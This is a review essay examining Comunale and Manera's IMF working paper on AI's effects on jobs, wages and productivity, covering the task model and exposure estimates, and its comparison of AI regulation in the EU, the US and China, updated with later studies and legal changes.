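# Comunale and Manera's IMF review of the economics and regulation of AI

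## The paper, how it was made and the model it starts from

*The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI*, by Mariarosaria Comunale and Andrea Manera, surveys research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, wages, productivity and growth. It also surveys the rules that governments have begun to write for AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published it as a 69-page working paper on 22 March 2024.

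Both authors are economists at the IMF. Comunale previously worked at the Bank of Lithuania and writes mainly on international macroeconomics. Manera has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2020 he wrote a study with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how the US tax code favours machines over workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation underlies most of the review's discussion of jobs. The model is a standard framework, but Manera had already worked with it, so the choice was not neutral.

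The IMF issues working papers as "research in progress", to draw comments and start debate. The views in them belong to the authors and not to the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, so it would be wrong to report this paper's findings as the IMF's.

### A survey without a search protocol

Comunale and Manera wrote a narrative survey, in which they discussed the studies they thought important one by one. They do not state which databases or search terms they used, or how they decided which studies to include. The review covers information up to 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. In the acknowledgements they thank a colleague, Hites Ahir, for the AI news in his daily newsletter, which they call "a key input". They disclose in appendix notes that they structured the sections on EU, US and UK rules "with the help of gen-AI tools"; the section on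 China has no such note. It is unclear how much of the wording came from the tools. The EU section includes the guess that the AI Act "will likely require" careful handling of personal data, which is odd because they could have checked the text.

A survey made this way can show that a certain result exists, that two good studies disagree, or that a line of research rests on old data. It is much weaker on claims that involve counting. When Comunale and Manera write that "most studies" agree on something, they mean most of the studies they picked, and nobody can rerun the search to see whether another team would have picked the same ones. Their ranges have the same problem. The one they give for the gain in sales per worker at firms that adopt AI, 0 to 6.8%, is just the lowest and highest figure from three studies. Claims that no research exists are the weakest, because readers can't tell whether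 the research is missing or the search was incomplete. Comunale and Manera seem aware of this, and put "to our knowledge" in front of their main claim about what economists have not studied.

That caution applies most to their finding that regulators have concentrated on matters, such as ethics and privacy, that economists have mostly not studied, because this finding depends on an absence of research. They also find that theory points to AI affecting most occupations and transforming growth, while the measured effects on employment and productivity remain inconclusive. Their third finding is that rules differ widely between countries, each of which has to balance safety against attracting AI investment.

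Four months later, Comunale and Manera (2024) published a six-page brief with the same main title through SUERF, a European network of central bankers, regulators, academics and finance practitioners. They extended their sources to mid-May and updated the account of the AI Act to the text published that July. The brief is in some ways the better introduction, because it explains the economic model more plainly. It also contrasts private-sector forecasts, which imply that AI will raise GDP by up to 15% over ten years, with Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of 0.7%, a comparison the long paper came too early to include.

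By June 2026 the RePEc index of economics papers listed 15 works that cite Comunale and Manera. They cover subjects including financial crises, competition policy, text mining at central banks and, in a World Bank paper, the exposure to AI of workers in poorer countries. Another IMF team, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), cite the review in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* as a survey of firm-level studies on AI other than generative AI. This is probably the right way to use the review, though it is narrower than the title suggests.

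### Machine learning and generative AI

The restriction to "AI other than generative AI" comes from a distinction used throughout the review. Comunale and Manera use "machine learning" for systems that predict, classify, recognise patterns or analyse text and data, and "generative AI" for systems that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT. They acknowledge that generative AI is technically a branch of machine learning, so the split is a working convention. They use "AI" on its own to cover both.

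They had a practical reason for it. Generative AI became central to economic debate only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and firm data arrive slowly. The job-advertisement studies in the review stop in 2018 or 2019, and its adoption figures for the EU date from 2021. So nearly all their evidence on what happens inside firms that adopt AI concerns the older technology. For generative AI they had experiments, a few early market studies, and estimates of which tasks it might affect. More recent firm data are now available. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, uses a survey of Italian firms that runs to 2024.

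The review's evidence on machine learning comes from observational data on firms, while its evidence on generative AI comes from controlled trials on individual workers. If the trials show larger gains than the firm data, the newer technology may be better, or the trials may capture gains that are lost when a whole company has to reorganise around a tool. Nothing published by March 2024 could separate the two explanations.

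### The task model

Comunale and Manera rely on the task model to connect such scattered evidence to jobs and wages. Economists had earlier used this model to study industrial robots. It treats the production of any good or service as a list of tasks. Workers of various skills can do some of them, machines can do others, and either can do many of them. Employers assign each task to whichever is cheaper.

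When AI improves, some tasks become cheaper to do with a machine than with a person, so firms automate them. Firms then need less labour for the same output, which is the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms can lower prices and sell more, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

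Suppose, for example, that one unit of a product takes 100 equal tasks, each an hour of work, and AI takes over 20 of them. A unit now needs 80 hours of labour instead of 100. For employers to want as many hours as before, output has to rise by 25% (100/80 = 1.25). The required rise in output grows faster than the share of tasks lost. If AI takes over half the tasks, output has to double.

Whether output rises that far depends largely on how much money the machines save. If AI costs nothing and labour was the only expense, the cost of a unit falls by 20%. Customers who keep spending the same total then buy 25% more, and labour demand recovers in full. If AI instead cuts the cost of those 20 tasks by only 30%, the cost of a unit falls by 6%, the same spending buys about 6.4% more, and labour demand ends up roughly 15% below where it started. The example ignores extra demand in other sectors,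 which can offset some of that fall. In this model, the danger to workers comes from technology that is just good enough to replace them without making anything much cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worked out in 2022 what this means for pay. In simplified form, for a given group of workers:

Δ ln *w* ≈ (1/λ) × (Δ ln *Y* − *d*) + *r*

Here *w* is the group's wage, *Y* is total output, and *d* is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over. The symbol λ measures how readily production shifts from one task to another when their costs change, and *r* is what the group gains or loses as demand moves between industries and displaced workers look for other tasks. The bracket combines the two opposing effects from the example, with output growth raising the wage and task losses lowering it. If λ is 1, *r* is zero and output grows by 5%, the wage falls by about 5% for a group that loses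 10% of its tasks and rises by about 3% for a group that loses 2%.

Comunale and Manera report that, when applied to past automation, the model explains half of the decline in labour's share of income across US industries between 1987 and 2016. They are more doubtful about applying it to AI, because robots mostly replaced the people who did a task, whereas AI may help them do it. This help, which economists call complementarity, is good for output but less clearly good for employment. If AI also lets workers finish the remaining 80 tasks in 10% less time, a unit of output needs only 72 hours of work, and output has to rise by 39% before employers want as many hours as before. Each hour is worth more, though, and may be paid more.

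Comunale and Manera's brief lists four quantities needed to estimate AI's economic effect, which are how many tasks AI can profitably take over, how much it saves on each, how much it helps workers in the tasks they keep, and how other inputs such as capital respond. They found no work on the last. Acemoglu used fewer quantities to reach his figure of 0.7% for total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). According to Misch and colleagues, he multiplied the wage-weighted share of US tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable (23%) and by the cost saving on each (15%).

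### What "task exposure" measures

The first number in that product measures task exposure and is derived from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which the review also uses. Three of the study's four authors were at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The study used O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, judged whether a large language model (the kind of system that runs ChatGPT) could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality.

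Each task fell into one of three classes. It was directly exposed if the chatbot alone would halve the time it takes, exposed with extra software if someone would first have to build a tool on top of the model to achieve that, and otherwise not exposed. The main measure counts a directly exposed task in full and one that needs extra software as half. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed with extra software, therefore scores 40%.

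On this measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure is very sensitive to the weighting. By the human ratings, it is 3% if only direct exposure counts and 49% if tasks that need extra software count in full. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, that their raters knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs, and that barbers came out with reasonably high exposure.

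Comunale and Manera report Eloundou and colleagues' headline figures correctly but change the verbs. In their version, up to four in five US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks "replaced" by language models, and the most exposed 19% "stand to lose" half or more. Eloundou and colleagues wrote "affected" and "impacted", and they deliberately defined exposure so that it does not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them. In their introduction, Comunale and Manera also cite the study as an example of research in which higher exposure means higher employment risk, which Eloundou and colleagues did not claim.

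The stronger word has some support. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their own labels, they found that the AI model could usually do the core of a task that passed the 50% test, or nearly all of it. Still, the task model gives very different results depending on whether AI replaces tasks or speeds them up. If half of a worker's tasks are exposed, all of equal length, and AI replaces them, output has to double before her employer wants as many hours of labour as before. If she keeps those tasks and does each in half the time, the whole job takes 75% of the hours, and output has to rise by a third.

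Comunale and Manera recognize that the question is open. Elsewhere in the review they describe most exposure studies as agnostic about what exposure entails, and in the brief they write that most don't indicate which tasks AI will displace and which it will complement. The 80% and 19% figures are best read as estimates of how much American work language models could affect, not forecasts of how many people will lose work.

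## What exposure estimates, firm data and experiments show about jobs and productivity

### Correcting exposure for complementarity and cost

Exposure estimates would be more useful if they separated the jobs AI threatens from the jobs it helps. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* for the US, the UK, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. They started with an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links ten AI applications, such as language modelling, to 52 human abilities and then to the occupations that need them. They then used the occupational characteristics in O\*NET to adjust the index for complementarity, so that a job counts as less at risk if AI is likely to help the worker.

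Clerical workers and judges both have high exposure to AI, but in *Artificial Intelligence Implications for the Future of Work*, a set of IMF slides that uses this method, clerical workers have little to shield them from displacement, while judges are treated as shielded. The IMF reasons that social, ethical and physical circumstances, as well as the skill a job needs, can keep people doing a task even when AI could do it.

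Pizzinelli and colleagues found that rich countries look considerably more exposed than poorer ones, but that the gap shrinks after adjusting for complementarity, the potential for AI to help workers rather than replace them. Within countries, women and highly educated workers are more exposed, and the best paid tend to be in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity. These findings rest on a guess about which jobs society will protect, and the study did not observe AI actually helping or replacing workers such as judges or clerks.

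The same line of research produced the IMF's widely quoted claim that about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in high-exposure occupations. The IMF's chart divides high from low exposure at the median score, so "high" means high relative to other occupations. The percentages don't measure how much of anyone's job AI can do. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking of occupations, and therefore the 60%, might not change at all.

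Comunale and Manera cite a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, that separately estimates the shares of total employment exposed to automation and to augmentation, in which AI helps workers. In high-income countries, 5.5% of employment is exposed to automation and 13.4% to augmentation. In low-income countries, the figures are 0.4% and 10.4%. The share exposed to automation is therefore about 14 times higher in high-income countries, while the share exposed to augmentation is only about 1.3 times higher.

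*Disruption without Dividend*, a 2026 paper by the ILO and World Bank, covers 135 countries and shows the same broad pattern, with lower automation exposure in developing economies and similar potential for augmentation. The ILO warns, however, that many of these economies may face disruption before any productivity gains, because of gaps in digital access and differences in how people do their work.

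Those differences in how people work also make measures that apply US job descriptions abroad less reliable. An accountant in a low-income country may do much less of her work on a computer than an American accountant does. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) uses country-specific task data and puts exposure in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries. Most of the gap comes from differences in tasks within the same occupation, which a measure based on job titles would miss.

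None of these corrections accounts for whether using AI would be worth the money. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They identified 420 tasks that a vision system could do, surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate the system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building and running it over five years. In their example, a bakery has five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain.

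Svanberg and colleagues found that US businesses could profitably automate tasks accounting for 23% of the wages paid for vision work. Comunale and Manera instead report 23% as the share of exposed jobs with at least one task worth automating, or 8% of all jobs. They also report that the tasks worth automating account for only 0.4% of non-farm wages. I wouldn't give this last figure the most weight, because it isn't a forecast for AI in general. Together with the 23% of vision wages, it implies that vision tasks account for less than 2% of non-farm wages.

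The bakery result also assumes that each firm pays for its own system. A supplier that sold the same camera software to thousands of bakeries could spread the cost among them. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), from the same MIT group, compared the two arrangements in a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, and also let firms automate part of a task rather than all or none of it. About 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, and the share rises sharply when one service covers the whole economy.

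Most of the saving in the firm-level case comes from partial automation. Accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches perfection, so a firm may do best to buy a fairly good system and keep people for the cases it gets wrong. Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last rather than lead to full automation. That depends on the last few points of accuracy staying expensive, which is hard to be confident about given how quickly AI has improved.

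Exposure scores have become outdated for the same reason. Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks against the language models of 2023. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are not a representative sample of jobs, but the increase shows that exposure scores from 2023 are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

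### What happened at firms that took up AI

Firm records show what companies did, but their main weakness is that companies choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do are often larger or already growing faster.

The review's range of 0 to 6.8% for the gain in sales per worker also combines estimates for three different kinds of firm. Babina and colleagues used employee résumés to find US firms that were building up AI staff, and detected no increase in sales per worker. Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated a gain of 4.4% at firms that use AI. Alderucci and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.8% at firms that had patented AI inventions. Inventing AI is very different from buying a chatbot, so the top of the range is a poor guide to what an ordinary adopter would gain.

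Babina and colleagues found that AI investment raised firms' sales, employment, market value and product innovation. A zero effect on sales per worker can therefore still mean that firms are expanding, with sales and staff growing at the same rate. The economy as a whole may not gain, because an adopting firm may be taking customers from its competitors. Comunale and Manera raise this problem for studies of industrial robots, and it applies equally to AI.

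The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Establishments that advertised for more machine-learning skills cut their other vacancies, which could mean that AI was replacing some of the work. The researchers found no effect on the economy as a whole, and thought this was because too few firms had adopted AI. In India, Copestake and colleagues also found that other job postings and the wages on offer fell, even as adverts asking for AI skills carried a salary premium of 13 to 17%.

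The effects on jobs look milder in case studies. Milanez examined 100 uses of AI in eight countries in 2021 and 2022, and only 23% of firms reported fewer jobs for the workers affected. Those firms moved people to other tasks. This is reassuring about the first year or two, but firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, which would take longer to show up.

According to Li and colleagues, more recent work by Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it, because workers shift to their remaining tasks. Two employees with the same average exposure could therefore face quite different prospects.

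Newer data do not show large productivity gains from AI. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and compared those that adopted AI with similar firms that had not. The average gain was small, arrived late and soon faded. Firms that used AI for marketing, administration, computer security or workflow automation had larger gains that lasted. This fits the idea that how a firm uses AI matters more than whether it uses it at all, though when many uses are compared, some will look good by chance.

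Low adoption helps explain why economy-wide effects were hard to find in the older data. Comunale and Manera report US adoption of just over 18% in 2018 and EU adoption of 7.9% in 2021. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the US one weights firms by employment, so large companies count for more. The EU one is a share of firms with at least ten employees and, according to a note in the review, counts only those using two or more AI technologies.

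The EU wants more than 75% of companies to use AI by 2030. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used survey data from 15 EU countries for 2021 to 2025 to study what keeps firms from adopting it. Lack of data or expertise, incompatible systems and doubts about AI's usefulness became more closely associated with low adoption over the period, while cost and legal or privacy worries became less so. They caution that firms may notice a skills shortage only once they start using AI, so some of these obstacles could be a result of adoption.

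### Experiments with individual workers

The best-known workplace evidence on generative AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large company that gave its agents a chat assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. In the 2023 version, which covered 5,179 agents, access to the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The version published in 2025 covered 5,172 agents and put the average at 15%.

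In the later version of the paper, less skilled agents became about 30% more productive. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions reflected the best agents' habits and spread them to the others. Agents retained some of what they learned, since they remained more productive than before they had used the assistant even during software outages, when it gave no suggestions.

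In the task model, a 15% gain means the same number of issues takes about 13% fewer hours. The company may then need fewer agents, depending on how many more issues it has to resolve. The study can't show whether it does, because the data did not include wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. It also covers only one firm and a tool built on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

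*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI assistance improved customer-service agents' interactions with customers but did not make them any more successful at resolving problems. The tool also disrupted the work of top performers. The earlier study concerned technical support for businesses, where conversations are long and complicated. Because the setting matters so much, it would be unwise to apply that study's 15% figure to every call centre, let alone to every office.

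Other experiments gave people a set task outside their normal job. Noy and Zhang had participants do professional writing tasks online, some with access to ChatGPT. Those with access worked faster and wrote better, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding exercise in half the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants did better with GPT-4 on some tasks and worse on tasks beyond its abilities. These designs isolate the tool's effect well, but they leave out meetings, checking, waiting for colleagues and the rest of a working day.

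Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists, an AI system, and radiologists working with the AI, and concluded that it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI rather than to both. Radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction when it differed sharply from their own view, and so lost much of its potential benefit. Comunale and Manera discuss this study alongside experiments on generative AI, but the tool predicts from images, so the evidence is about machine learning.

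### From task savings to economic growth

Forecasts for the whole economy use these small studies as inputs. Comunale and Manera report a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption, and a McKinsey estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year up to 2040. Cette and colleagues cite a McKinsey figure of 2.5% a year. The two McKinsey figures must measure different things, and the larger one probably includes other kinds of automation.

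Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reached a much lower figure. His method, based on a standard result called Hulten's theorem, multiplies the three inputs that Misch and colleagues report:

19.9% exposed × 23% profitable × 15% cost saving ≈ 0.69%

The first two numbers give about 4.6% of tasks. The abstract of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives a slightly lower total, with total factor productivity rising by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year.

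The weakest input is the 23% share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable. Acemoglu took it from Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which assumes each firm builds its own system, and applied it to tasks that mostly involve language. Firms can rent a language model for a small fee, so the profitable share could be much higher. But even if every exposed task were profitable, the total gain would be only 3% over ten years (19.9% × 15%), still below Goldman Sachs's estimate. A much larger gain would require AI to affect more tasks, save more on each, or do something the formula leaves out, such as speeding up research.

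Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and affects them more strongly. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek went further and suggested a gain of 33% over 20 years. They started from the experiments on writers and call-centre agents, then allowed for AI to make knowledge workers across the economy more productive. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on the same two experiments. They disagree mostly about how widely the results apply, which better experiments on individual workers would not settle.

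Comunale and Manera's brief exaggerates the gap between estimates by comparing 15% with 0.7%, because the first figure is for GDP and the second is for total factor productivity. GDP can grow by more than productivity because firms also invest in new equipment. The 15% looks like Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year multiplied by ten, which would make it a productivity figure too. MIT Sloan gives GDP estimates for both, with 7% worldwide from Goldman Sachs and about 1% for the US from Acemoglu. The disagreement is still large, but the ratio is about seven to one instead of more than twenty to one.

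### The missing task-level data

Comunale and Manera attribute much of the uncertainty to inconsistent measures and a lack of data. The US estimates they collect could all be right because they measure different things. Pew Research put 19% of workers in the most exposed occupations, Goldman Sachs put employment exposure at 25%, and another McKinsey study forecast that generative AI would automate 8% of working hours by 2030.

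The review's first finding, that even the direction of AI's effects is uncertain, is better supported for employment than for productivity. None of the firm studies it cites on sales per worker found a decline, and most of the experiments found gains. It is still unclear how large the gains are outside the settings studied and who receives them.

As a remedy, they propose measuring exposure with two separate figures, the share of tasks that AI takes over and the share where it helps. Take two jobs, each with 100 one-hour tasks, 70 of them exposed to AI. A single exposure score would be 70% for both. In the first job, AI replaces 20 tasks and makes workers 15% faster at the other 50 exposed tasks, so the same output takes about 73 hours of work instead of 100. In the second, AI replaces 50 tasks and speeds up the other 20 by the same amount, so the same output takes about 47 hours.

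Kogan and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI would lower workers' earnings by 4% on average, with losses of 6 to 8% in routine jobs such as office administration and about 2% in fields such as management and law. Their model was based on the effects of technologies patented since the 1980s. In it, the help from AI made up for the tasks it took over in almost every occupation, and the losses came from experienced workers whose skills went out of date. The size of these estimates depends on an assumption that the most exposed workers would lose 10%.

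To replace such assumptions with measurements, researchers would need records, from firms with and without AI, of which tasks go into each product and who or what does them. Comunale and Manera cite as a precedent a study of the effects of mechanisation that the US Congress commissioned in the late nineteenth century. Published in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*, it collected this kind of information for work done by hand and by machine.

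## How the paper compares the rules of the EU, the United States and China

Comunale and Manera concentrate on three documents: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and China's Interim Measures for generative AI. For each, they ask which of six problems it covers and whether it restricts AI systems before they cause harm or penalises companies afterwards. This comparison is easier to check than their survey of economic research because anyone can read the legal texts.

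### Six reasons to regulate

The six problems are competition, privacy, copyright, military use and national security, ethics and bias, and financial stability. Comunale and Manera chose them because they were prominent in public debate or in regulators' stated aims.

Comunale and Manera worry more about competition in hardware than in AI models. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, and China produced 98% of the world's raw gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. Competing in models looked easier because extra training data brings diminishing returns, firms can rent computing power, and developers can cheaply adapt open-source models to specialised jobs. However, some abilities may appear only in very large models, which would favour the biggest companies.

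AI could also help companies exploit their customers. Comunale and Manera distinguish charging each customer a different price, which mostly moves money from buyers to sellers, from manipulating people into buying things that harm them, which leaves society worse off.

The privacy argument is about an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not cause it. Suppose a company wants to predict a woman's health from her shopping. If enough people like her sell their records cheaply, the company can work out her health without paying or asking her. Acemoglu has shown that this can push the price of personal data to zero, even for people who value their privacy. AI models can also leak personal information from their training data, and the EU's general data protection law does not explicitly cover models.

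The copyright questions are whether developers may train models on protected works and who, if anyone, owns what the models produce. The national security fear is that countries will rush AI weapons and hacking tools into use because the first to have them gains an advantage.

Bias can have different causes. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used healthcare algorithm that led to Black patients receiving less care than white patients because it used expected costs as a stand-in for medical need. Correcting this removed the bias. Lambrecht and Tucker placed a gender-neutral advert for science and technology education on social media, and the platform's algorithm showed it to more men than women. Women were more expensive to advertise to, so other advertisers outbid it. Rules on testing and data quality could help with the healthcare algorithm, but they wouldn't fix the advertising algorithm,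 which was buying the cheapest audience.

AI could threaten financial stability if many firms' systems adopted similar strategies and all sold at once. Regulators might struggle to respond because they couldn't see how the systems worked.

This list omits jobs, the subject of much of the review, and physical safety, one of the AI Act's main purposes. The comparison therefore doesn't count a law's provisions on either, however thorough.

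### The EU's AI Act

The European Parliament approved the *Artificial Intelligence Act* by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but attaches many obligations to them. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no duties for any other systems, such as spam filters.

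A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to identify and manage the software's risks, test it, train it on representative data and keep records. The company would also have to tell customers about the software's limits and design it so that a person can supervise it. Before selling the software, the company would have to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements, and register it in an EU database.

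Comunale and Manera correctly call the EU's approach ex-ante, meaning that the rules apply before any harm occurs. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the company, not an official, assesses the system. Among those uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

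The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's summary of the rules, providers of these models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

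Comunale and Manera mix the two sets of rules when they describe general-purpose models as including "high risk" ones. The high-risk category applies to uses of AI, while the category for models is systemic risk. The same model could run a spam filter and a recruitment tool, and only the recruitment tool would be high-risk.

They also get the fines partly wrong. Article 99, in the European Union's *Chapter XII Penalties*, sets three maximums:

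| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, such as those on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The review gives 1.5% of turnover as the maximum fine in the lowest tier of the EU's AI Act, but the final Act sets it at 1%. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the difference is €50 million. Negotiators announced the 1.5% figure in December 2023, so Comunale and Manera probably took it from a summary of the political agreement. They also describe the middle tier as a penalty for "a failure to notify unacceptable applications", but it covers a much wider range of duties. They leave out that the maximum for small firms is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. A start-up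 with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000 for using a banned system, not €35 million.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and helps coordinate enforcement. Comunale and Manera say the Commission established it on 8 March 2024, but the European Union's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* traces it to a Commission decision of 24 January.

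The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little later than the review expected. Its duties were always going to start in stages, and the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, except the high-risk duties |
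| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities meant to enforce the duties were ready in time. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

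A company that sells a recruitment system before 2 December 2027, for example, can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, although AI products change so often that few may be able to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

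The amendment tightened the law in some ways, adding the two bans and giving the AI Office more power, including over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the high-risk duties, the core of the ex-ante approach that Comunale and Manera describe, had not yet applied to anyone by December 2026, so nobody can say from experience what they cost or what harm they prevent.

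### The US executive order

The United States had no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main document was the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order set out eight priorities and left the details to individual agencies. The Department of Commerce, for example, had to write guidelines on watermarking AI-generated content.

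Most of this work could produce only guidance. The main exception was a reporting duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry, to require these developers to report to the government and share safety test results. The initial threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's threshold. Several experts on a panel at Brookings, a US think tank, considered the reporting duty the most consequential part of the order.

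The order also stood out for its attention to jobs. It directed the president's Council of Economic Advisers to assess AI's effects on the labour market, and the Secretary of Labor to identify ways to support displaced workers and publish good practice for employers. Comunale and Manera point out that none of this bound employers. Even so, the order came closer than the other two documents to addressing the economic questions in the first half of the review.

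President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. In July 2025 he signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and keep what his administration considers ideological bias out of the models the government buys.

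States have filled part of the gap in federal regulation. A law California passed in September 2025 restores some of the disclosure that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Colorado's 2024 law is closer to the AI Act because it sets duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

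Congress was still considering very different proposals in late 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

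Comunale and Manera described the US approach as "taking shape", which was reasonable in March 2024, but they could have stressed more how easily it could disappear. Ten months after they finished, a new president cancelled the document that nearly all of their US comparison relies on.

### China's Interim Measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. They are much narrower than the April 2023 draft, which also covered research and development.

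In China, a company that runs a public chatbot is responsible for the chatbot's output, as a producer of online content would be. It must train the model on data from lawful sources, take steps to prevent discrimination, and avoid collecting unnecessary personal information. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the government.

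Content control is a much larger part of China's measures than of the EU or US documents. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Zou and Zhang also identify the safety and security of information content as a particular focus of the measures.

Comunale and Manera describe China's approach as ethical design and content rules combined with ex-post liability. The term "liability" is doubtful here, because economists use it to mean that a company pays for the harm it has caused, but Article 21 of the measures provides for warnings, orders to correct a problem, suspension of the service and, in serious cases, criminal charges. Comunale and Manera also list civil prosecution, which Article 21 does not mention. The duties on training data and security assessment also look more like ex-ante regulation, so China's approach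 differs less from the EU's than Comunale and Manera's description suggests.

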